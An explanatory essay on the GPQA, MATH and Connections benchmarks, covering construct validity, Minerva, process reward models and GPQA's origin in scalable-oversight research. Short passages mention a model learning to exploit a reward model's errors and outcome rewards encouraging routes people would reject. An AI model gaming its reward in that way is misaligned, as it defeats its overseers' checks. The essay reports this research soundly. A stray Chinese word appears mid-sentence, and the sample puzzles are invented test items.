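# GPQA, MATH and the Connections puzzle as tests of reasoning models: what each measures and how they differ

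## What the three tests ask, and what a score means

GPQA contains graduate-level science questions with four options each. MATH contains problems from high school mathematics competitions, each with a single final answer. Connections is a daily *New York Times* word game in which the player sorts sixteen words into four groups of four. Researchers have used all three to test language models that write out their working before they answer. The same model can rank high on one test and low on another.

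A large language model is a computer program that produces text. "Large" refers to the number of adjustable values inside the program, which runs to billions. Kearns (2026) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that developers optimise these programs to predict the next word in a sequence. People wrote much of the text on the internet while arguing, calculating or recalling facts, so, as Kearns points out, a program that gets better at continuing such text also gets better at modelling the products of that thinking. It is harder to tell whether the program also does anything like the thinking itself.

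A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. An ordinary language model can produce one when told to work step by step. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Reinforcement learning rewards some outputs and penalises others, and in mathematics the reward can depend simply on whether the answer is correct.

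The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, illustrates the difference with a riddle: what is dark, starts out high up, gets ground, and ends by drowning? A model that answered straight away chose a sugar cube, then explained the darkness by saying the cube was in coffee. A reasoning model went through the clues one at a time, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and chose the coffee bean.

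A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. The marker compares the model's answers with an answer key, the list of answers that count as correct. Accuracy is the share of tasks the model gets right, with one attempt per task unless the tester states otherwise. The three sample tasks below are made up in the style of the real ones.

### A science question with four options

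> A strain of the bacterium *E. coli* has two defects: its lac repressor cannot bind DNA, and it has no adenylate cyclase. The strain is growing on glucose. Which change will most increase its production of the enzyme β-galactosidase?
>
> (A) adding IPTG to the medium
>
> (B) adding cyclic AMP to the medium
>
> (C) inserting a working copy of the lac repressor gene
>
> (D) replacing the glucose with glycerol

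The answer is B. The cell controls the gene for β-galactosidase in two ways. A repressor protein binds to the DNA and blocks the gene until lactose, or a stand-in such as IPTG, removes it. An activator protein turns the gene up, but only when bound to cyclic AMP. The enzyme adenylate cyclase makes less cyclic AMP when glucose is plentiful.

In this strain the repressor is already inactive, so IPTG has nothing to remove, and adding a working repressor would only shut the gene down. Removing glucose normally raises cyclic AMP levels, but through an enzyme that this strain lacks. Supplying cyclic AMP from outside makes that enzyme unnecessary.

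To answer this question, a solver needs specialist facts and has to draw an inference from them. Any molecular biology textbook has the facts, but probably not this particular pair of defects. A hasty search for ways to switch on β-galactosidase will turn up IPTG, which is the standard laboratory method but the wrong answer here. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation for a ready-to-run version of the test, similarly describes the real questions as written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry to test understanding that goes beyond a basic internet search.

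Testers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA. Epoch AI (2024), a research group that runs its own evaluations of leading models, describes this subset as higher-quality and challenging. In Epoch AI's version, the model has to give its choice as the word "Answer" followed by a letter, and a reply in any other form gets no credit.

With four options, a model that picks letters at random will be right about a quarter of the time. This is the guessing floor, the score that random answers in the required format would earn. Epoch AI reports that some weak models scored below it because they formatted their answers badly.

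### A competition problem with one boxed answer

> How many whole numbers *n* from 1 to 100 make *n*(*n* + 1) a multiple of 12?

Since 12 is 4 times 3, and 4 and 3 have no common factor, the product *n*(*n* + 1) must be a multiple of both 4 and 3. One of *n* and *n* + 1 is odd, so the other must be a multiple of 4, and *n* therefore leaves a remainder of 0 or 3 when divided by 4. One of them must also be a multiple of 3, so *n* leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 3.

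A number meets both conditions if it leaves a remainder of 0, 3, 8 or 11 when divided by 12, so exactly four of any twelve consecutive numbers qualify. The numbers from 1 to 96 form eight groups of twelve, which gives 32. Of the four numbers left over, only 99 qualifies, so the answer is 33.

Every step uses only knowledge that a good school pupil has. The problem is difficult because the solver must find the right first move (splitting 12 into 4 and 3) and then carry out every later move exactly. A solver who forgets the last four numbers answers 32 and receives no credit.

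The MATH dataset is meant to test problem-solving ability, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) define in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* as analysing a problem, picking good heuristics from a large set of possibilities, and chaining them to reach an answer. They contrast this with "plug-and-chug" calculation, where the method is obvious and only the arithmetic remains.

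On MATH, the model puts its final answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box. A program extracts the answer, converts it to a standard form so that 0.5 and 1/2 count as equal, and compares it with the key, a method called exact match. The program checks only the boxed answer, so a solution that is sound until a slip in its last line gets no credit. The questions are not multiple choice, so a blind guess will almost always fail.

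### Sixteen words and four groups

| ROOT | HINT | GOLF | CRICKET |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZING | TRUNK | POINTER | POLO |
| RUGBY | TIP | BARK | SUGGESTION |
| LEAF | CLUE | TENNIS | BRANCH |

The player has to find four groups of four words that share a theme, without being told the themes. Three themes are easy to spot in this grid: parts of a tree, sports, and pieces of helpful advice. But five words fit each one. ROOT, TRUNK, BARK, BRANCH and LEAF are all parts of a tree, GOLF and TENNIS are both sports, and TIP means roughly the same as HINT.

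The solver can start with ZING, which fits none of the three obvious groups. Changing its last letter makes ZINC. The same change turns GOLF into GOLD, LEAF into LEAD and TIP into TIN, and no other word in the grid becomes a metal this way. Removing these four words leaves exactly four in each of the obvious groups.

LEAF, GOLF and TIP are red herrings, words that seem to fit a group they do not belong to. In *Connecting the Dots*, Samadarshi, Mustafa and colleagues (2024) distinguish this kind, where a real group has too many candidates, from a second kind, where a few unrelated words suggest a group that is not in the puzzle. The grid has the second kind too. A programmer may see BRANCH, POINTER and ROOT as computing terms and look for a fourth. LEAF is also a computing term, but choosing these four would leave BARK and TRUNK without a group.

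A Connections solver has to search through the words' meanings, and sometimes their spellings, to place each word in exactly one group. A proposed group may make sense and still be wrong because the remaining words can't form valid groups.

*Missed Connections* (Todd, Merino and colleagues, 2024) reports that sixteen words contain 1,820 possible groups of four and can be divided into four such groups in 2,627,625 ways. A single random guess at the complete solution will therefore almost certainly fail. The newspaper game is more forgiving because the player submits one group at a time, learns whether it is right, and loses only after four mistakes. Each correct group also removes four words from the grid, so a player who finds the other three groups gets the hardest one without having to solve it.

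### Right answers, ability and reasoning

A high score on one of these sets can be taken to show three things. The第一 is that the model answered these particular items correctly, which the score does establish if the answer key is correct and the marking is fair. A stronger conclusion is that the model can do this kind of task, including items it has never seen. The strongest is that the model reasons well, meaning that it reaches its answers by steps that actually support them.

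People tend to move from one of these claims to another without noticing, because the same score seems to support them all. The history of the three tests centers on two inferences, from right answers to ability at the task, and from that ability to quality of reasoning.

Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test score is evidence for a claim about what the test is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined the construct validity of 445 benchmarks for language models. It distinguished the phenomenon of interest, the task that stands in for it, the metric that scores the task, and the claim that someone bases on the result. Only about half of the articles it reviewed offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

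Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, as their worked example. They accept it as a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school math questions. They are less comfortable treating its scores as a measure of "logical reasoning". The problems and scores are the same under both interpretations, but the second needs a further argument, which nobody has supplied.

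Right answers on a test may not show ability. One reason is contamination, which means that test items or their answers were in the model's training data, or that the model can look them up during the test. The items may also be unrepresentative of the task. Bean and colleagues give the example of competitions that forbid calculators, where problem writers choose numbers that are easy to handle on paper. Success on those problems does not predict success with larger, messier numbers. This matters because, as Kearns puts it, users and policymakers care less about any particular mathematics benchmark than about whether the system can do mathematics, since they may want it to file taxes or price insurance.

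Kearns is somewhat reassured that there are many mathematics benchmarks, because averaging over them should reduce the effect of the faults in each. This works for independent faults, such as stray errors in the answer keys. It works much less well for faults that many benchmarks share, such as being publicly available on the internet.

Larger models do better at nearly everything, so when researchers use standard statistical methods to extract an underlying ability from many benchmark scores, they largely get a proxy for model size, as Kearns documents. High scores on both a science test and a mathematics test therefore need not reflect a single skill. Better evidence for a common skill would be transfer, where training on one kind of task improves performance on another.

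Test scores can be used to compare models only if the scores differ enough. A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which model is better.

A correct answer doesn't show that the solver reasoned well. In the problem about multiples of 12, a model might notice that four numbers in every twelve qualify, divide 100 by 3, and round to the nearest whole number to get 33. The marking program will accept this correct answer, but the method ignores the incomplete run of twelve at the end. If the limit were 103 instead of 100, the same method would give 34, while the correct count would still be 33.

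The coffee bean is a milder case. In its chain of thought, the model took the clue about being high up to mean on a shelf, though it more plausibly refers to the plant the beans grow on. The model also argued that the pencil and the candle fit well, but the reason it gave counts against them. Neither mistake changed its answer.

How a model reaches its answers may not matter much to someone who only wants answers to questions much like those in the test. It matters more to someone who hopes to rely on a model where there is no answer key, because the working may be the only thing they can check. Bean and colleagues hold that, for many of the abilities benchmarks target, how a model reaches an answer is as important as whether the answer is right.

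Connections makes it unusually easy to see the difference between a correct answer and correct reasoning, because each group has both members and a reason they belong together. A player who has found the groups for trees, sports and advice can submit the remaining words, GOLF, LEAF, TIP and ZING, without noticing that each is a metal with its last letter changed. Samadarshi and colleagues acknowledge that their human players may have completed the last group this way. For the models, they counted both correct groups and correct groups with a correct explanation, and a human judge compared each explanation with the puzzle's own name for the category. GPQA and MATH are usually marked only on the final answer, which is a letter in GPQA and the contents of a box in MATH.

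## 2021 to 2023: MATH and the boxed answer

Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH, the oldest of the three tests, in 2021. Language models could already carry out long routine calculations, and the test's makers wanted problems in which the calculation is the easy part. The name stands for "Mathematics Aptitude Test of Heuristics". A heuristic is a rule of thumb for approaching a problem, such as trying small cases or drawing a figure.

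MATH contains 12,500 problems from several decades of American school competitions, 7,500 for training models and 5,000 for testing them. They cover seven subjects: prealgebra, algebra, intermediate algebra, precalculus, geometry, number theory, and counting and probability. Each problem has a difficulty level from 1 (easiest for people) to 5 (hardest), relative to its subject, so a level 5 problem in prealgebra may well be easier than a level 3 problem in precalculus. Diagrams are written as short pieces of drawing code, so a text-only model can attempt the geometry problems. Every problem comes with a worked solution, which isn't used in marking but can be used to train models.

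Two of the test problems show how wide the range is. One asks which number besides 15 has a square of 225. Another asks for the smallest possible value of this expression, where *x* lies between −1 and 1:

> √(58 − 42*x*) + √(149 − 140√(1 − *x*²))

The problem is easier to solve by reading each square root as a distance than by using calculus, which leads to an ugly equation. The point with coordinates 7*x* and 7√(1 − *x*²) lies on a circle of radius 7 around the origin. Its distance from (3, 0) is the first square root, and its distance from (0, 10) is the second. The expression is therefore the length of a path from (3, 0) to (0, 10) through that point. Since (3, 0) is inside the circle and (0, 10) is outside, the straight line between them crosses the circle, so the shortest path has length √(3² + 10²) = √109.

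### From the box to the mark

Before comparing a boxed answer with the key, the marking program deletes spaces and units, converts the different typesetting commands for fractions to a single command, and changes common decimals to fractions. If the key has 4(*x* + 1)(*x* − 1) and the model boxes 4(*x* − 1)(*x* + 1), the answer counts as correct because the rules allow factors in any order.

The answer keys follow formatting rules, so there is usually only one way to write the right answer. For example, probabilities are simplified fractions, and polynomial terms run from the highest power to the lowest.

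These rules concern an answer's formatting. According to its documentation, AG2's *is_equiv*, a later copy of the marking function, ignores differences in units, fractions, square roots and superfluous typesetting. Two expressions can differ in more than formatting and still have the same value, as 1/√3 and √3/3 do. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, used a computer algebra program to recognise such pairs. Two laboratories using different checkers can therefore mark the same answers slightly differently. Later researchers counted the errors that answer checkers make.

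### Six students and twenty problems

To get a rough idea of how people would do, Hendrycks and colleagues gave six university students an hour to solve 20 randomly chosen test problems by hand. All six studied computer science, and four were co-authors of the paper. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8 problems, one who was ambivalent solved 13, and two who liked it solved 14 and 15. The best two solved 18 each. One of them had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world championship for school pupils, and missed two problems only because of arithmetic errors.

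The paper's introduction gives the lowest and highest scores as percentages, 40% and 90%. Twenty problems are too few to make these figures precise. If a person can solve a share *p* of all the problems, the standard error of their score on a random sample of *n* problems is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For *p* = 0.4 and *n* = 20, this is 11 percentage points. The 95% Wilson interval, which works well for small samples, runs from 22% to 61% for the student with 8 correct answers and from 70% to 97% for the medallist.

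So the check separates the weakest participant from the strongest, but it cannot rank the three in the middle. All six also worked on the same 20 problems, so every score is too high if those problems happened to be easy. Participants had an hour, or three minutes per problem, a limit the models did not face. Hendrycks and colleagues put expert performance at 100% in principle, given enough time.

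### An extrapolation to 10³⁵ parameters

Models tested on MATH in 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. The best was a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. It had first trained on about five million computer-generated exercises and another hundred thousand from the teaching website Khan Academy. GPT-3, more than a hundred times larger, scored 5.2% without this training, with only eight solved examples in its prompt.

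Larger versions of GPT-2 did only slightly better than smaller ones. Going from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters raised accuracy from 5.4% to 6.9%, or about 1.3 percentage points per tenfold increase in size. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that this trend would continue, and concluded that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. At that rate, going from 6.9% to 40% takes 26 more tenfold increases, which brings 1.5 billion parameters to roughly 10³⁵.

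This is a very long extrapolation from four models that differ in size by a factor of 15. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that size alone would not be enough and that progress would need new algorithms, not that machines would fail at MATH.

The best GPT-2 model's accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3% when it wrote out a full solution before its answer, a result that looks stranger today. The researchers suspected that one wrong line led the model to write more wrong lines. Even when given the entire reference solution except the final answer, a GPT-2 model with 0.7 billion parameters got only about 40% right.

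Some correct answers came with invalid working. One problem asks for the minimum of (*a*² + *b*²)/(*a* − *b*), where *a* and *b* are positive numbers with *a* > *b* and *ab* = 8. GPT-2 wrote several lines of inequalities that do not follow from one another, then boxed the correct answer, 8. On another problem, its solution was sound and shorter than the official one, but the marking program gave it the same credit as the first.

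Steinhardt, one of the makers of MATH, paid professional forecasters to predict the best score in each of the next four years. They expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and a little over 50% by June 2025 (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). Steinhardt found the second figure surprisingly high. At least one person had called the dataset pointless because it was too far beyond what models could do.

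### Minerva

On June 30, 2022, the target date of the first forecast, Lewkowycz and colleagues at Google reported that their model Minerva had scored 50.3% on MATH. They made Minerva by further training PaLM, a general language model, on 38.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from scientific preprints and web pages containing mathematics. Their cleaning procedure kept the formulas intact. The prompt showed four problems with worked solutions, and Minerva wrote out its own working in the same way.

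| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one attempt | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Extrapolating the 2021 results gives a score of roughly 10% for a model with 540 billion parameters, and PaLM scored 8.8% at that size. PaLM gained more from size than GPT-2 had, about 4 points per tenfold increase in parameters, but even at that rate, a model would need more than 10¹⁹ parameters to reach 40%. The 2021 paper was right that increasing size alone would not be enough. Most of Minerva's gain over PaLM came from training on mathematical text. The smallest Minerva, on a single attempt, beat a PaLM more than sixty times its size.

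The rest came from majority voting. The researchers had the model solve each problem many times (64 times for the largest version, 256 for the others), grouped the solutions by final answer, and submitted the most common one. This works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong and usually only one right answer. A right answer that appears in 30% of attempts will be submitted as long as no wrong answer is more common. The one-attempt score of 33.6% is therefore the fairest comparison with the 6.9% of 2021, and it is still almost five times as high.

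Majority voting was an existing technique, and the main novelty, according to Lewkowycz and colleagues, was the training data, so neither ingredient was much of an algorithmic breakthrough. The 62-billion-parameter version passed 40% with voting, though it was about 24 powers of ten smaller than the extrapolated size. Smaller models have since passed 40% without voting. In *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured an average of 45.8% over a range of prompts for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

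Hendrycks and colleagues had guessed that writing out steps would start to help models once the steps no longer confused them. Minerva's success fits that guess but isn't a clean test of it, because Lewkowycz and colleagues did not report Minerva's score on MATH without written-out steps.

The forecasters had expected a score like Minerva's to take four years. Steinhardt notes that how their forecast looked depended heavily on the date. The best earlier result that Lewkowycz and colleagues could cite was still the 6.9% from 2021, so if Minerva had appeared a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic. The forecasters missed that a score could jump. One reader commented on Steinhardt's post that hardly anyone had yet tried the test, and that such a short record called for a much wider range of predictions.

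Others made the same mistake. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) describes a tournament in which generalist forecasters with strong records gave only a one-in-twenty chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. They made this forecast around the time Minerva came out and later raised it. By June 2023 the best score was 69.6%.

That record left out systems that could run their own programs. One of these reached 84.3% in August 2023, and a reader asked Steinhardt why it should not count. The reply was that the competitions forbid calculators, as did the test given to the six students, and that many of the hardest problems become far easier with one. Problems from the AIME, the hardest contest in the set, have whole-number answers below 1,000, so a short program can often find the right answer by trying them all, without using the idea the problem was written to test.

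### Feedback on each step

Minerva's right answers did not always follow from its working. Lewkowycz and colleagues took 100 MATH problems and read the 62-billion-parameter version's solutions to those it had answered correctly. They estimated that about 8% of its correct answers across the dataset rested on incomplete or incorrect reasoning. The share rose with difficulty, to 30% at level 5. (They also looked for memorised problems, a question that later tests pursued further, and found little sign of them.)

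These cases also matter for training, because a model rewarded only for its final answers gets the same reward for a lucky solution as for a sound one. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI paper by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), compared two ways of training reward models, which are models that score solutions. An outcome reward model learned from whole solutions marked right or wrong by their final answers, while a process reward model learned from a label on every step.

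A program could produce the first kind of label, but people had to produce the second. They read solutions line by line and marked each step as positive, neutral or negative, stopping at the first negative one. A neutral step was correct but made no progress towards the solution. The labellers knew the correct final answer but did not see the reference solution, so that they would not favour its method. The researchers mostly chose solutions that ended in a wrong answer but that the current reward model rated highly, since each of these had to contain a mistake that the reward model had missed. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

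To score a new solution, the process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates. A solution with five steps at 0.99 and one at 0.3 scores about 0.29, so a single doubtful step can give the whole solution a low score.

The researchers tested each reward model by having it score 1,860 solutions to each problem, all written by a model built from GPT-4. A program then checked the boxed answer in the solution with the highest score. The process reward model's choices were right on 78.2% of problems, while the outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote. The process reward model's lead grew with the number of solutions, partly because a majority vote misses a right answer that few solutions reach. In one of the researchers' examples, a trigonometry problem, only about one attempt in a thousand succeeded, and the process reward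 model still picked a correct one.

The model also made mistakes. In one solution, an error in adding up test scores gave a class average of 83.33 instead of 84, and the reward model flagged it. The reward model did not flag an error in another solution, to a problem where Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, which holds the same five colours, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The solution gave the chance that the bags end up unchanged as 1/6, but the correct answer is 1/3 because Bob has two balls of the colour Alice gave him when he draws.

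Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of the two reward models was not quite fair. The models had learned from different solutions, and the outcome labels marked solutions with faulty reasoning as correct if they reached the right answer. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large process reward model replaced the human labellers. They trained small reward models on identical solutions and varied only the type of label, using a verdict on each step, a single verdict on whether every step was correct, or a check of the final answer. Labels on each step gave the best results at every amount of data. The single verdict came second, well ahead of the final-answer check.

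Both losing methods gave one label per solution. The second-place method, a single verdict on the working, did better than the other because it did not reward solutions that reached the right answer by luck. Labelling each step helped further because it identified where a wrong solution had gone wrong. Another model produced both the step labels and the single verdicts, so the experiment does not directly show what the same amount of human labelling would achieve.

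The advantage also held on 234 questions from exams too recent to have been in GPT-4's training data. The process reward model chose correctly on 72.9% of them, against 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. Uesato and colleagues had earlier compared the two methods on grade-school arithmetic and found no real difference in final accuracy. Lightman and colleagues attributed that to the smaller amount of feedback in the earlier work.

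Lightman and colleagues also saw an argument for safety in their results. Rewarding steps encourages working that people can follow and have approved, while rewarding outcomes encourages any route to the right answer, including routes that people would reject if they saw them. Safer methods often reduce performance, but here the safer method performed better. However, the researchers used their reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, and they measured success by the boxed answer, as others did.

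Human labels for steps proved expensive, and later researchers looked for substitutes. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes some of them, including Math-Shepherd, which has a model continue from a given step many times and judges the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. LeanPRM takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Process reward models have had trouble beyond the problems they were developed on. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding by Zheng and colleagues that existing ones typically fail on mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH.

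*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) raises a further objection. A process reward model is itself a trained model, so a model that learns from its scores can learn to exploit its errors. Checking final answers by program had largely removed that weakness, but it doesn't check the working.

### What remained of the test set

The labelling project also changed the test. The researchers were collecting labels on several solutions to each training problem, and feared that their reward models would overfit the 7,500 training problems. So they moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into the training set and tested only on the other 500. They had picked these at random, and the mix of subjects and levels was similar to that of the full test set. Developers usually report the scores of reasoning models on these 500 problems, known as MATH-500.

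Steinhardt did not accept the 78.2% as a record because the forecasting rules barred training on the test set, and the process reward model had been trained on most of it. He instead counted the 69.6% that the same paper reported without the process reward model. Anyone who trains on all of PRM800K has also trained on most of the test set and can fairly test only on the remaining 500 problems.

A sample of 500 problems gives less precise scores than the original 5,000. At an accuracy of 78%, the 95% interval is about 3.6 points either way, compared with 1.1 points for the full set, so a gap of a couple of points between two models may be due to luck. By the start of 2025, there was little room left for models to differ. Barnett's (2021) question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025*, resolved at a best score of 94.8%, which is equivalent to 26 wrong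 answers on MATH-500.

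## 2023: GPQA and questions that cannot simply be looked up

In November 2023, David Rein and colleagues at New York University released GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", a set of questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists can settle the answers, but capable people from other fields usually can't, even with the whole web to search. By contrast, anyone who remembers school mathematics can, with patience, check a solution to a MATH problem.

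### A judge who knows less than the model

Rein wanted to study how to supervise AI models. According to MindStudio, a software company, the idea for GPQA came from thinking about how people could evaluate a model's output in fields where they lack expertise. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes as supervising "AI systems that are more intelligent than humans".

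A common way to study the problem, based on a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra, involves a non-expert, a model that knows more, and experts who know more still. The non-expert judges whether the model's answer is right, using whatever help the method under study provides. Researchers then check that judgment against an answer from the experts, who otherwise take no part.

This design needs questions whose answers experts agree on, so that the verdict can be marked. The non-expert must also be unable to find the answer alone, because otherwise a correct verdict would not be evidence that the method works.

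Researchers have tested debate this way, with two debaters arguing for different answers and a judge choosing between them. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which Rein co-wrote, used questions about short science fiction stories. Judges became more accurate when skilled human debaters replaced weak AI ones. The paper warned, however, that debate might work differently on questions that draw on a large body of scientific knowledge. A debater can often settle a question about a story by quoting a sentence from it, but there may be no sentence to quote that would settle a question in organic chemistry.

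*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) included GPQA's scientific questions among the tasks on which weaker language models judged the arguments of stronger ones. The 2026 debate study instead used ten scientific and technological discoveries, in five experiments with 507 people. Debate made the human judges more accurate, but its effect on weaker language models ranged from significant improvement to decline. The researchers also had to guard against judges already knowing the answer, because a correct verdict would then not show that the debate had helped.

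Most developers now use GPQA without a judge and report only a model's accuracy. Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* that even people with a PhD in the field make many mistakes on these questions, so developers have used them to show that step-by-step working helps outside mathematics and programming. In 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* used GPQA as its representative example of a classical reasoning benchmark.

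GPQA was originally meant for oversight experiments, which did not require its questions to test reasoning. A question of pure recall would also work if outsiders could not find the answer.

### From a draft question to the Diamond set

*GPQA* defined experts as people who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field, and *SuperGPQA* (2025), a much larger successor, adopted the same definition. An expert wrote a question with four options. A second expert in the same field answered it and pointed out problems, such as ambiguous wording or another defensible option. The writer then revised the question, and another expert answered the new version.

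Finally, people with expertise in other fields tried the question. They had a financial incentive to get it right and unrestricted access to the web, and they spent an average of more than 30 minutes per question. Agreement among experts is evidence that a question has a correct answer, while failure by the outsiders is evidence that the answer is hard to look up.

The main set contains 448 questions. It excludes questions whose answers the expert checks did not support well enough and questions that non-experts found too easy. GPQA Diamond is a stricter selection of 198 questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes these as the questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts answered incorrectly.

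That description can't be quite right. Balachandran and colleagues give the experts' accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%, but it would be 100% if both checkers had answered every question correctly. The two checkers gave 396 answers to the 198 questions, and about 74 of those must have been wrong. The makers probably also kept some questions that a checker answered wrongly, if the checker accepted the official answer after seeing it. This better fits Balachandran and colleagues' own description, in which both experts need only "agree on the problem definition and answer".

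### Five human scores

| Who answered | Which questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA's non-experts, with the web | whole collection | 34% |
| GPQA's expert checkers | whole collection | 65% |
| The same experts, discounting mistakes they recognised later | whole collection | 74% |
| The same experts | Diamond | 81.3% |
| People with PhDs recruited by OpenAI | Diamond | just under 70% |

GPT-4, the strongest model tested in the paper, scored 39%, slightly above the non-experts and far below the experts. An oversight experiment needs a model that falls between these two groups. The non-experts scored only 9 points above the 25% expected from guessing.

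Experts scored 65% on questions in their own field, which may seem low. GPQA's makers reviewed the errors and found that many experts recognised their own mistakes once they had seen the answer. Leaving those mistakes out raises the score to 74%. Zollicoffer and colleagues wrongly describe this figure as leaving out flawed questions. The GPQA paper, as quoted in the newsletter From the New World, attributes many of the errors to "the question's sheer difficulty". The remaining disagreements are a mixture of expert errors and faulty questions, and later researchers tried to find the faulty questions.

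The experts' 81.3% on Diamond is a poor guide to what another expert would score, because the makers used those same experts' answers to choose the questions. Suppose a teacher sets a long exam, then deletes every question that either of two pupils got wrong. Those two would now have perfect scores, but an equally good third pupil probably wouldn't.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose an expert has an 85% chance of answering each question correctly in one half of a set and a 45% chance in the other half, for an average of 65%. Two such experts try every question, and the dataset keeps only the questions both answer correctly. About 78% of those come from the easier half. A new expert of the same ability would score 76% on them (0.78 × 85% + 0.22 × 45%), while the original two score 100%. The new expert scores above 65% because the kept questions are easier, but the 24-point gap between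 the new expert and the original pair comes entirely from the selection. Diamond's actual rule was looser, so the distortion is smaller but in the same direction.

Selection lowers the non-experts' score on Diamond in the same way. If three people guessed at random and only the questions that at most one of them got right were kept, their accuracy on those questions would be 17%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

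The selection effect can be avoided by giving Diamond to experts who had no part in choosing its questions, as OpenAI did in 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1, the company's first reasoning model, had outscored the people with PhDs it recruited to answer them. A news report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* gives the experts' score as just under 70%, against 78% for o1. Others give it as 69.7%, which is 138 of the 198 questions. These experts scored more than 11 points lower than the original checkers, as expected from the selection effect, although the two groups may also have differed in ability or effort.

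People often confuse these figures. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* presents the 65% and 34% as Diamond scores, although they come from the whole collection. *FrontierScience*, an OpenAI paper about a later science test, attributes an "expert baseline of 70%" to the original GPQA paper. The chemistry blogger who wrote *Improvement in reasoning performance of LLMs over time* (2026) could not find 69.7% in the GPQA paper.

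OpenAI's announcement also omits much of what readers need to interpret the comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of models in chemistry and biology, asks for the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and, for experts, their fields. OpenAI said only that the participants had PhDs, so it is unclear whether, for example, a physicist had to answer biology questions.

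The blogger assumes so, but it seems more likely that OpenAI mostly matched experts to questions in their own fields. If only a third of each expert's questions were in their own field, and they answered all of those correctly, they would have needed about 55% on the rest to score 69.7% overall. But GPQA's own experts made many mistakes in their own fields, and its outsiders scored only 34% with web access and plenty of time. If OpenAI's experts did no better than those outsiders on unfamiliar subjects, more than half of their answers must have been in their own fields, even if they got all of those right.

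*SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting experimental results, has a cleaner expert baseline. It used a separate group of experts, about three-quarters of them with doctorates, and matched each expert to questions in their subfield.

OpenAI claimed only that o1 was better at "some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve". Human experts settled the answers in the answer key, so, as the blogger points out, even a perfect score could not show ability beyond that of experts working together. The best model listed by Artificial Analysis now scores 96.3%, which is higher than any of the human figures.

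### Specialist knowledge or reasoning

Evaluators disagree about what GPQA tests. Vals AI says in *GPQA Diamond* that the questions "require deep reasoning", while Inspect Evals classifies the test under knowledge.

From the New World argues from the test's design that GPQA measures knowledge. The non-experts were highly educated researchers in other subjects, and there is no reason to think that they reason worse than the experts. Since they still failed, they must have lacked quite specific expertise, so it is false to call GPQA a reasoning benchmark. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) also takes the gap between experts and non-experts as a sign of how much domain knowledge the questions require.

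The same gap can support the opposite view. The outsiders had over half an hour to look up facts on the web, which contains most of what is in a graduate textbook. If missing facts were the whole problem, they should have scored much better than 34%. The experts had the knowledge and still got about a third of the answers wrong, though some of these errors were slips that they recognised afterwards. A chemist who commented on the From the New World essay praised a question that asks for a count of reaction products, and thought most organic chemists with a PhD would not reach the right number without writing out the possibilities one by one.

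Neither argument is conclusive, because experts have more than factual knowledge. For the invented question about *E. coli* in the first section, an outsider could look up adenylate cyclase and read that it makes cyclic AMP, but might still not see that this rules out one of the options. Knowing which facts matter comes with expertise, but using that knowledge looks a lot like reasoning. Human experts have both the facts and the skill, so their scores don't show how much each contributes.

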